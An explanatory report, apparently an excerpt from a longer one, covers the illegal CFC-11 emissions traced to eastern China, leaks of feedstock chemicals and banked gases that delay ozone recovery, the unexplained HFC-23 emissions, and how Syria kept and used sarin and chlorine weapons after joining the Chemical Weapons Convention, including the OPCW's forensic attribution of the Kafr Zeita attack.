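Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China provided further evidence that the CFC-11 was newly made. Manufacturers usually make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and some of it escapes in the process. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10.9 ± 2.0 Gg in 2014–2017, then fell to 6.2 ± 1.4 Gg in 2018–2019. Other chemical plants emit carbon tetrachloride too, but it is unlikely that their emissions happened to rise and fall at the same times as those of CFC-11.

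CFC-12 is weaker evidence. Factories that make CFC-11 typically produce some CFC-12 too, although they can avoid this. Eastern China's CFC-12 emissions held steady at about 3 Gg a year until 2016, rather than declining as scientists would have expected, and then fell to almost nothing.

In 2018, right after the first paper came out, the Environmental Investigation Agency looked for the buyers by investigating Chinese foam makers. Its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the illegal use the agency found as widespread. Most of the industry is in the area that Rigby and colleagues identified a year later. The agency had an interest in a dramatic finding, but it couldn't have known which area the inversions would identify.

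Foam makers also had a plausible motive for using CFC-11. Adcock and colleagues mention suggestions that HCFC-141b, a legal substitute for CFC-11, had become harder to get while demand for building insulation was growing.

If the gas went into foam, factories must have made far more than escaped into the air. Only 25 to 45 per cent of the gas escapes while it is produced and the foam is made and installed, and the rest stays in the foam's bubbles. Dividing the extra emissions of 13 Gg a year by those percentages gives production of 29 to 52 Gg a year. Eastern China's share of the extra emissions, 7 Gg a year, implies production of 16 to 28 Gg a year.

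The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, its advisers on industry, estimated worldwide CFC-11 production at 40 to 70 Gg a year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, gave a wider range of 25 to 100 Gg. Some of their assumptions gave up to 160 Gg, but they considered this less likely because the combined production reported by all developing countries had peaked at less than 50 Gg a year in the late 1990s.

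Even the advisers' estimate implies an illegal industry about as large as the developing world's entire legal industry once was. The illegal industry would have needed 45 to 120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride a year, while reported world production of that chemical for use in industry was 203 Gg in 2014.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that such estimates are too high because earlier studies underestimated leaks from old foam. They modelled how long buildings and appliances last and what happens to the foam afterwards, allowing for much more variation than earlier models had. Assuming no illegal production, they estimate global emissions of 43 Gg a year in 2014–2018, with a range of 26 to 56 Gg. The top of that range is 3 Gg below the low end of the atmospheric estimate, which is 69 ± 10 Gg.

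Liu and colleagues' model is a good reason to distrust the largest production estimates, but it doesn't explain the timing or location of the emissions. Old foam all over the world would have had to start leaking faster in 2013, much of it around two Chinese provinces, and then slow down abruptly in 2019. Their middle scenario also includes 25 Gg a year of unreported CFC-11 production.

### China's inspections

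Members of the Montreal Protocol discussed the emissions in November 2018 and asked their expert panels for reports. By then China had started its own inspections. According to Liu and colleagues, inspectors checked 1,172 companies in the polyether industry, which supplies an ingredient of polyurethane foam, and found that ten small ones used some CFC-11. The authorities seized 29.9 tonnes of illegally made CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials. They reported no evidence of large-scale use.

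These quantities are too small to explain the measurements. The seized gas amounts to less than 0.5% of the extra 7,000 tonnes that eastern China was emitting each year, and factories would have had to make more than 7,000 tonnes to emit that much. Montzka and colleagues (2021) also noted how little the inspectors had found compared with the emissions.

The inspectors may have missed most of the producers. The technical panel thought the gas could have come from one or more large plants or from very small ones making 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year. It would take 13 to 250 of these small plants to make 25,000 tonnes, and each would be easy to hide or dismantle.

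But much of the production may have ended before the inspectors arrived. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 dropped after 2016 and those of carbon tetrachloride in about 2017, while its CFC-11 emissions started falling only in about 2018. Emissions would fall in this order if factories stopped production first and foam makers then used up their stocks. Based on emissions of these chemicals, NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) dates the decline in production to 2017–2018.

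If so, production was probably already falling before the discovery became public in May 2018, and publicity can't explain the whole decline. The Conversation (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants "over the past several years". Those closures may have started the decline, and the inspections that followed the 2018 paper may have finished it. The evidence isn't precise enough to show how much each contributed.

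### The drop in 2019

World emissions were still about 70 Gg in 2018. In 2019 they fell by 18 ± 6 Gg, or about a quarter. NOAA gives these averages, in gigagrams a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The change in the global figures is more certain than the error margins make it look. Much of each ±10 comes from uncertainty about the lifetime of CFC-11, and an error in that lifetime would raise or lower all three figures together.

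The same observations that had revealed the increase also showed the drop. By late 2019 and early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling by 1.0 per cent a year, faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres returned to about its earlier size. At Mauna Loa in autumn 2019, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with the other pollutants from East Asia, although those pollutants still rose and fell together. The pandemic can't have caused the drop, because it reduced economic activity only from January 2020.

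Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global decline, about the same as its share of the increase. So emissions probably also fell in the places that nobody had located. Montzka and colleagues attribute the decline to tighter enforcement "in China and elsewhere". Foam makers outside the monitored area may have been buying from the same producers, but no measurements confirm this.

The return of emissions to their 2008–2012 level doesn't prove that all production had stopped. Old foam should have been giving off less gas by 2019 than a decade earlier, so emissions should have fallen below that level. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that emissions were still 1 to 50 Gg above what old foam and equipment would have released. Some of that excess would be gas escaping from foam that factories made illegally before 2019.

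*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports later measurements of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, taken at two sites in Zhejiang province, south of Shanghai. The sites are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from Zhejiang and four neighbouring or nearby provinces. Judging by the sequence of events from 2016 to 2018, monitoring carbon tetrachloride could give an earlier warning than monitoring CFC-11.

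### How much escaped

The extra 13 Gg a year was just under 4 per cent of the world's peak CFC-11 emissions, which were about 350 Gg a year in the late 1980s. The total for the whole episode is uncertain because nobody knows precisely what emissions would have been without illegal production.

Chipperfield and colleagues put the total excess from 2012 to 2019 at 120 to 440 Gg, depending on how quickly leaks from old foam and equipment declined. The low end assumes that leaks declined along their 2002–2012 trend. The high end uses the technical panel's model, in which they declined much faster after 2010. It is more than a year's emissions at the late-1980s peak. Assuming that leaks stayed at their 2008–2012 level gives an excess of only 70 Gg. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because leaks should have declined as the old gas ran out.

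More CFC-11 is still in the new foam. NOAA estimates that eastern China's new foam holds 75 Gg, with a range of 46 to 112 Gg. Montzka and colleagues estimate that new foam worldwide added 90 to 725 Gg to the 1,300 to 1,600 Gg in older foam. Their range is wide because both total emissions and the amount of gas that escapes when foam is made are uncertain. Enforcement against producers came too late to keep this gas out of the foam, and it will leak out over decades unless someone recovers or destroys the foam.

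The damage to the ozone layer is small. In models, every 1,000 Gg of extra CFC-11 delays the global ozone layer's return to its 1980 condition by about three years, so an excess of 120 to 440 Gg delays it by 0.4 to 1.3 years. For the Antarctic ozone hole, the delay is 0.5 to 3.1 years.

The emissions would have done much more harm if nobody had noticed them. A 2018 study estimated that if total CFC-11 emissions stayed at 67 Gg a year instead of declining, ozone-destroying chlorine would return to its 1980 level about 7 years later over the middle latitudes and about 20 years later over the poles.

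## How much escapes through permitted uses and old equipment?

Much of the ozone-depleting gas that still reaches the air is released legally. Chemical plants lose some of the controlled substances they use as raw materials, old foam and refrigerators leak, and exporters fumigate cargo with a pesticide that is otherwise banned. If the losses from chemical plants continue at their present rate, they alone could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

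### Why feedstock is exempt

A feedstock is meant to be used up, but some escapes during production, transport and use. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol urged one another to keep these losses down. The protocol's technical panel later estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of what they produced, and expected total losses to fall by 2000.

Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* why that forecast was reasonable. Carbon tetrachloride was a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and production of both was about to end. Nobody expected other ozone-depleting substances to become important feedstocks.

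Reported feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Some of the growth is a side effect of the protocol's success, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, the refrigerants now replacing HFCs. They also turn HCFC-22 into non-stick plastics and HCFC-142b into a polymer for electric car batteries.

The estimate of 0.5 per cent proved too low as well. After 2010 the world still emitted several tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Losses of 0.5 per cent of production, by-product emissions from making PVC plastic, and leaks from landfills and other old sites didn't add up to that much. Scientists made up the difference by assuming higher feedstock losses, now estimated at 4.3 per cent. This method can count emissions from an undiscovered source as feedstock losses, so the figure could include carbon tetrachloride from the illegal CFC-11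 factories.

For most other feedstocks, Reimann and colleagues use a loss rate of 3.6 per cent, the technical panel's sum of losses in production (2.5 per cent), distribution (0.5) and conversion into the final product (0.6). This rate fits an earlier estimate of 2 to 4 per cent, which they describe as the ratio of emissions measured in the air to the production that governments report.

### A seven-year delay

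To estimate the effect on the ozone layer, Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 under three assumptions about losses from 2024 onwards. They then calculated when stratospheric chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, would return to the 1980 level. The emissions below are in CFC-11 equivalents, the amount of CFC-11 that would do the same damage to ozone. They cover the chemicals used as feedstocks, including leaks of those chemicals from old equipment, but exclude CFC-11 and CFC-12.

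| Share of feedstock lost | Emissions in 2050 (Gg a year) | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5 per cent | 30 | 2066 |
| Current rate (3.6 per cent for most chemicals) | 63 (55–75) | 2073 (2072–2077) |

The 7-year delay (range 6 to 11) is the difference between the last two rows. It depends heavily on how much feedstock the world keeps using. Reimann and colleagues assume that production of carbon tetrachloride grows by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then levels off. If production of every feedstock kept growing until 2050 as it did in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years.

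The illegal CFC-11 emitted up to 2019 should delay ozone recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the one for feedstocks, because it covers an episode of about seven years, while the feedstock figure covers emissions until the end of the century.

The CFC-11 figure also refers to the recovery of ozone itself, while the feedstock figure refers to the chemicals that destroy ozone, which take longer to return to their 1980 level. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to recover in 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The organization may revise these dates in its next full assessment, due at the end of 2026.

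A fairer comparison is with the 2018 estimate that continued high CFC-11 emissions would have delayed the return of mid-latitude chlorine to its 1980 level by about 7 years. So if nobody reduces feedstock losses, they could do roughly as much harm as the CFC-11 violation might have done undetected.

### The argument over the exemption

In *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), the fluorocarbon industry objects, among other things, that counting tonnes exaggerates the growth in feedstock use. Weighted by damage to ozone, feedstock use peaked in 1993 and was below that level in 2022, because most of the growth since 1993 has been in less harmful chemicals such as HCFC-22. This is a good reason not to quote the 163 per cent figure on its own, but it doesn't affect the estimated seven-year delay, which already weights each chemical by the damage it does. Most of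 that delay comes from carbon tetrachloride, which is slightly more harmful per tonne than CFC-11.

The industry also questions the loss rates. The low end of the earlier range, 2 per cent, comes from air measurements of one solvent, methyl chloroform, and the high end, 4 per cent, is a standard default for chemical plants. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the ocean may release up to 30 per cent of the methyl chloroform that scientists had attributed to industry. Subtracting the full 30 per cent would lower the 2 per cent figure to 1.4 per cent, still nearly three times the original assumption.

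Companies in the European Union reported losing only 0.03 per cent of their feedstock in 2024. If these self-reported figures are right, plants elsewhere could cut their losses by about 99 per cent, which is an argument for regulating those plants. Europe accounts for less than 5 per cent of the world's feedstock production and use, so its low losses barely change the global average.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, wants governments to close the "feedstock loophole", a call linked in the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Reimann and colleagues say that reducing losses of carbon tetrachloride would help most. They add that some by-products, such as CFC-115, have no further use in current production, so plants could separate and destroy them.

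Governments haven't yet agreed even to collect better data. At their meeting in Nairobi in November 2025, some delegations objected to the extra work and asked why they should report on something the protocol doesn't count as production, according to IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Supporters answered that reporting would be voluntary and that emissions seemed much higher than anyone had assumed. Delegates deleted the invitation to submit emissions data and still couldn't agree on the rest of the text.

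One point of disagreement in Nairobi was halon-1301, a fire-fighting gas that factories also use to make the insecticide fipronil. The technical panel has discussed a loss rate of 26 per cent for it. Reimann and colleagues found the evidence for that rate inconclusive and used 3.6 per cent, but the higher rate would add another four years to the delay.

Another exemption covers methyl bromide, a pesticide that exporters may still use to fumigate cargo. The protocol's advisers reported that the amount of it in the air had stopped falling because this use continues, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Over the past decade, China and New Zealand have sharply cut their consumption of methyl bromide, while India and Pakistan have greatly increased theirs.

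### Old foam and equipment

Researchers call the chemicals still inside foam, refrigerators and fire extinguishers "banks". Nobody can measure a bank directly, because it is spread over millions of buildings and appliances. Researchers estimate its size by subtracting what they think has escaped from all the production ever reported. Errors in the assumed leak rate build up over the decades, and the estimate leaves out unreported production. Forecasts also depend on guesses about when people will demolish buildings and how fast buried foam leaks.

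This uncertainty can hide a violation. Older foam holds 1,300 to 1,600 Gg of CFC-11, so an error of one percentage point in the yearly leak rate changes expected emissions by 13 to 16 Gg a year, at least as much as the whole unexpected rise. Scientists noticed that rise because it was sudden. If illegal production had grown slowly over twenty years while leaks from old foam declined, they might have attributed the emissions to foam leaking for longer than expected.

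Some present-day emissions are just as hard to interpret. Reimann and colleagues put the "legacy and unexplained" emissions of carbon tetrachloride at 21 Gg in 2022, more than the extra CFC-11 emissions that caused alarm. Measured emissions of HCFC-141b, a foam gas that developing countries are phasing out, also differ from what models predict. IISD reports that when the European Union asked why at the July 2026 meeting, the foam experts suggested changes in how people use the chemical, the thermal properties of insulation, and indirect emissions. None of these would be a violation, but the experts had no firm explanation.

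Governments could shrink the banks by collecting and destroying old gas. The protocol's Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries list their used or unwanted chemicals and plan for their disposal, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). A worldwide estimate of how much there is should be ready for the members' 2027 meeting. In many developing countries, though, technicians lack training and few cylinders of used gas come back.

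Destroying everything would leave airlines without the recycled halon-1301 they still need to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. The protocol's fire experts already expect supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years. Unless manufacturers find a substitute, governments may have to decide whether to allow new production of one of the most damaging ozone-depleting chemicals.

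### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, is among the most potent greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment, which extended the protocol to HFCs, has required members that ratify it to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", even when the HCFC-22 is exempt feedstock. By the end of 2023 every country that reported making HCFC-22 had been under this obligation for more than a year.

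Far more HFC-23 reaches the air than governments and industry can account for. In *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) estimate global emissions in 2023 at 14.2 ± 0.7 Gg. Known sources should have released only 1.6 to 3.7 Gg, and reactions between other industrial gases in the air produce less than 0.22 Gg. That leaves 9.6 to 13.3 Gg unexplained, about as much by weight as the extra CFC-11.

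Reported and measured emissions of HFC-23 agreed closely for twenty years until 2014. A gap opened in 2015 and widened until 2018, as a few developing countries reported destroying more of the gas. The market for United Nations carbon credits, which had rewarded factories for destroying HFC-23, also ended in 2015. The technical panel noted the coincidence but said any link would be speculative.

Measurements at Gosan, the South Korean station that helped trace the CFC-11, show that eastern China emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023. China reported 0.9 Gg for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap, and the other monitored regions for only a few per cent more.

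The rest is hard to attribute. Montzka and colleagues have no recent measurements of HFC-23 emissions from Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. But these five countries reported generating only roughly 1.7 Gg of HFC-23 in 2023, about 7 per cent of the total from factories. Even if their factories had released all of it, more than half of the remaining gap would be unexplained. Plants in unmonitored parts of China may be releasing the gas, factories may generate more than they report, or there may be an unidentified source.

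In its account of the negotiations, the Environmental Investigation Agency argues that the gap raises compliance concerns. The measurements can't show whether factories are breaking the rules or miscalculating their emissions, and politics makes it harder to find out. At the Nairobi meeting, one delegation proposed asking the scientists for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the members dropped the mention of eastern China, IISD reports.

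### The Kigali meeting

More monitoring stations would help settle several of these questions, but the existing network is shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The ozone layer itself was doing well, though, and the organization's September bulletin ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO (2026)).

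Advisers had identified ten locations where new stations would be useful, most urgently in the global South. In Nairobi the members set aside $100,000 to continue assessing possible sites. When they met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, they discussed who would run the stations, pay for them, share the data and bear any liability. They couldn't agree on terms for the host countries and took no decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

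The members encouraged one another to share estimates of HFC-23 emissions based on air measurements and asked the scientific panel for further analysis. Sharing is voluntary, so a country can withhold measurements that would embarrass it.

The members also agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. In May the technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. The United States and several other donors considered such estimates too high because countries had not spent all of the previous allocation.

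Proposals to improve import and export licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade also failed. The members couldn't even agree on tools for countries to use voluntarily, and will discuss the subject again in 2027.

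## How did Syria keep and use chemical weapons after joining the convention?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, and by the following summer it had given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. It used the nerve agent sarin in attacks at least three times in 2017, and for years its helicopters dropped cylinders of ordinary chlorine on opposition towns. Inspectors had suspected since 2014 that Syria was hiding weapons, but they did not recover a hidden stock of munitions until May 2026, well over a year after rebels overthrew Assad.

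### Ghouta and the handover

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck opposition-held suburbs of Damascus in Ghouta, a farming belt. Sarin stops the body from breaking down the chemical signal that makes muscles contract, so victims suffocate. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, puts the dead at roughly 1,400, though some estimates are lower. UN inspectors were already in Damascus and confirmed the use of sarin within weeks, but their mandate barred them from saying who had fired the rockets.

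Human Rights Watch and other investigators concluded from the type of rocket, the trajectories and the scale of the attack that government forces were responsible, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Assad's government blamed the opposition but gave no evidence.

Syria had not yet joined the convention at the time of the Ghouta chemical attack. The United States and its allies then threatened to bomb Syria. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Syria agreed to join and hand over its stockpile, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts. The convention took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013.

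Syria declared mostly ingredients for sarin and mustard gas rather than filled weapons. The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

Inspectors had no independent measure of how much Syria had started with. They could check that a declared factory had been destroyed, but they couldn't rule out one that Syria hadn't declared. No member requested a challenge inspection. OPCW staff instead looked for contradictions among Syria's documents, samples and interviews. They have reported 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical warfare agents and munitions.

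### Sarin that Syria had not handed over

On 24 and 30 March 2017, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin bombs on Ltamenah, an opposition-held town north of the city of Hama. On 4 April, another sarin bomb killed more than 80 people in nearby Khan Shaykhun. Syria should have had no sarin left by then, and no means of making it.

Chemists could test where the sarin at Khan Shaykhun came from, because inspectors had kept samples of the ingredients that Syria gave up in 2014. Syria made sarin from a compound called DF, and its manufacturing process left distinctive impurities. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found the same impurities at Khan Shaykhun and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. Syria could have kept some DF back in 2014 or made more later by the same process, and either would have violated the convention.

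Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the attack had come from. The Syrian government kept using chemical weapons. In April 2018, a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, led to a second, larger round of strikes by the United States, Britain and France.

### Chlorine from ordinary cylinders

Syria didn't need a hidden stockpile of chlorine, because it could buy the chemical lawfully and routine declarations didn't cover it. Helicopter crews were dropping chlorine on opposition towns by April 2014, while ships were still removing the ingredients for sarin from Syria.

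The weapon was a yellow industrial gas cylinder that the crew pushed out by hand. It burst on impact. Chlorine gas is 2.5 times as dense as air, so it sinks into basements, caves and trenches, where people shelter from ordinary bombs. From October 2016 Syrian forces fitted the cylinders into metal cradles with three fins, which kept them steady as they fell.

Chlorine killed far fewer people per attack than sarin. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, attributes 217 chemical attacks and 1,514 deaths to the government (SNHR (2026)). If Ghouta alone killed more than a thousand people, the other attacks killed at most about 500 in total, or fewer than three each on average. Some attacks were far deadlier than that average, including the one at Douma, where investigators identified by name 43 people who had died from the gas.

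Syria's diplomats argued that dropping chlorine on open country would be militarily futile. OPCW investigators agreed that its direct military effect was limited, but concluded that Syrian forces used it to frighten people and impose control. Chlorine was also cheap, and possessing it did not prove that a government had chemical weapons. Destroying stocks and factories made sarin harder for the government to obtain but had no effect on its supply of chlorine.

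### Who was allowed to name the attacker

The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014. Its members interviewed witnesses, collected samples and determined whether someone had used a chemical weapon. They could not name the attacker, even when witnesses described helicopters and only one side in the civil war had them.

In August 2015 the Security Council filled this gap with a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW. The joint team blamed the government for three chlorine attacks and the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. Russia, Assad's most powerful ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in October and November 2017, and the investigation ended.

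Russia has no veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 the convention's members voted by a large majority to have the organisation identify attackers itself. It created the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later. The team examines cases where the fact-finding mission has confirmed an attack but the joint investigation never determined who was responsible. It has reported on seven incidents, attributing six to the Syrian government and one to Islamic State.

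The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened. Other international inquiries use the same standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The team can't compel anyone to testify, convict anyone or formally declare that a state has broken the convention. It passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors.

### A cylinder in Kafr Zeita

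In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published the team's fifth report, about a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita, north of Hama, on the evening of 1 October 2016. Nobody died, but the gas injured at least 35 people. The investigators set out to test whether someone had staged the attack to discredit the government, as Syria and Russia often claimed about such incidents.

Their main piece of evidence was a ruptured yellow cylinder, which the fact-finding mission had obtained in April 2017. Its markings showed that it was a chlorine cylinder made in 2001, but not whether it had released gas in Kafr Zeita that night. An opposition group could have brought in an empty cylinder, or one from an earlier attack, and filmed actors pretending to choke.

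The chemical evidence came from rust, paint and brass. Rust from the cylinder's neck contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from its body, as a jet of chlorine escaping at the top would cause. Chlorine also reacts with fatty acids in the yellow paint to form a measurable compound, and the paint near the neck contained 21 times as much of it as the paint on the body.

Part of the brass valve had broken off, and the broken surface was red-brown in a photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack. Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc, and chlorine removes the zinc from its surface, leaving reddish copper. When a laboratory exposed similar brass to chlorine gas for 30 minutes, the brass turned the same colour. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid browned it only slightly.

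The red colour also showed that the exposure was recent. By the time inspectors photographed the cylinder months later, a white crust had covered the red surface. On a valve from a 2018 attack in the town of Saraqib, this change took no more than two weeks. The team therefore ruled out that the cylinder was left over from an earlier attack. To fake the evidence with an empty cylinder, someone would have had to apply several chemicals in the right places and proportions, and the team found no sign that anyone had.

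A ballistics expert calculated from the dent that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular. It could not have reached that speed if someone had pushed it off the side of the valley, which was 20 to 30 metres high. An object that falls 30 metres reaches only about 24 metres per second (the square root of 2 × 9.8 × 30). Even without air resistance, it would have to fall about 735 metres to reach 120 metres per second.

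Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops and compared the results with the damage. Three possibilities remained: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane below 150 metres. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. An aeroplane would also have had to approach in a direction that none of the witnesses described.

The opposition had no aircraft, and only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace over the town. The investigators found no indication that Russia had taken part. They used the cylinder's size and weight to identify the helicopter as an Mi-8 or Mi-17, and concluded that it had flown from Hama airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit.

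The evidence for the airbase is weaker than the evidence for the helicopter. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team Hama's flight records for that day, and they show no suitable take-off. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records, which is plausible but means the records can't count against the conclusion. The team had to rely on satellite pictures showing which bases had the right helicopters, and on witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching for aircraft around Hama on behalf of warning networks. It also obtained recordings that supposedly captured the pilot talking to flight control, but couldn't authenticate them.

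Even if the team had the wrong airbase, the government would still be the most likely attacker. The weapon's design is also evidence against the government. Kafr Zeita was the first known attack with a cylinder in a finned cradle, and Syrian forces later used the same design repeatedly. Anyone staging the scene would have had to guess a design that the air force would use later. The team could not establish who ordered this attack, although it had information that the high command had delegated authority to use chlorine to field commanders.

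The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and reached their conclusion more than nine years after the attack. People in Kafr Zeita were posting about the attack on social media within the hour, so the delay was in proving who had done it. With CFC-11, by contrast, scientists took five years to notice that anything was wrong.

### What Syria and Russia answered

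Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons against Syrians. It refused to let the identification team into the country and never gave the team concrete evidence for its account of Kafr Zeita. The refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent government might also distrust a hostile inquiry, but it meant that nobody could test the government's alternative explanations against its own records.

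Russia's explanations changed from case to case. For Khan Shaykhun, Russia first suggested that a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel chemical workshop, then that someone had set off a bomb on the ground. The joint investigation examined the crater, the bomb fragments and the chemistry of the sarin, and concluded that the bomb had come from the air.

The most serious challenge came from an OPCW inspector, who argued in an engineering assessment leaked in 2019 that somebody had probably placed the two cylinders at Douma by hand. The OPCW's management said that the inspector had lacked access to much of the evidence, but critics suspected management of suppressing an inconvenient finding. The identification team re-examined how the cylinders got there, using new experts and simulations, and concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both. Its analysis answered the engineering argument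 in detail but didn't satisfy people who distrust the OPCW.

Russia still argues that inspectors cannot assume everything they found belonged to the Syrian government. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that armed groups had repeatedly controlled large parts of Syria and that Islamic State had known how to make chemical weapons (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026, meeting transcript). Islamic State did use mustard gas, but inspectors found the latest munitions in central Syria and near the northern coast, and the government held most of that territory throughout the war. The bombs were also made for aircraft that Islamic State did not have.

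### How many attacks?

The Syrian Network for Human Rights has documented 222 chemical attacks between December 2012 and February 2024. It attributes 217 to the government and the other five to Islamic State.

In *Nowhere to Hide*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, a research organisation in Berlin, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) counted 336 chemical attacks and also attributed about 98 per cent to the government. They graded reported incidents by the strength of the evidence and left out those they couldn't substantiate. Their count is about 50 per cent higher than the Syrian group's, even though it ended five years earlier, so they and the group must either define an attack differently or differ in whether they count several strikes on one town as a single event.

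Official investigators have confirmed far fewer attacks. The joint investigation and the identification team have together attributed 13, ten to the government and three to Islamic State. The government's share of these is only 77 per cent, but this is a poor guide to its share of all attacks because the identification team picks cases for their severity, the quality of the available evidence and the chemical involved.

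Schneider and Lütkefend found that about 90 per cent of the attacks happened after Ghouta. That would be roughly 300 attacks in five and a half years, nearly all by a government that had promised to give up its chemical weapons. The exact total is uncertain, but the two independent counts agree closely on who was responsible. Both rely heavily on witnesses in opposition areas, who would have been more likely to report attacks by the government than by its enemies.

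### What came to light after Assad fell

Assad fled to Russia on 8 December 2024. The new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised inspectors full access when they visited Damascus two months later. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. Former weapons experts told OPCW staff that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme, according to the organisation's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

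The search was slow and dangerous. Samples that inspectors took from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and later samples contained a second one. In January 2026 Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. By 10 March fighting in the region had stopped all site visits, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The OPCW's staff left the country a week later and returned in the spring.

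In October 2025, partly because of the risk of theft, the OPCW's Executive Council decided to let Syria destroy chemical weapons remnants quickly where they are found, in exceptional cases. The OPCW must supervise the destruction, and inspectors must still be able to verify the result and preserve evidence of past attacks. Russia objected that this set a dangerous precedent.

In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's representative to the OPCW said that searchers had found more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin, according to the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the rockets were of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta. The bombs matched those used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

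The matching weapons show that the government made a false declaration in 2013 and had hidden the kinds of munitions that investigators described years before the find, but they don't prove who fired the originals. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time, said the find confirmed what his staff had been reporting since 2014.

In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, an ingredient for nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. The bombs were in the convention's category three, which Al-Monitor (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and the equipment for releasing chemical weapons.

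The OPCW's members had already restored Syria's voting and other rights in July, after suspending them in 2021 because of the old government's attacks. Syrian authorities have arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme. In September, Syria's UN ambassador said the authorities were preparing the first court hearing on the weapons' use.

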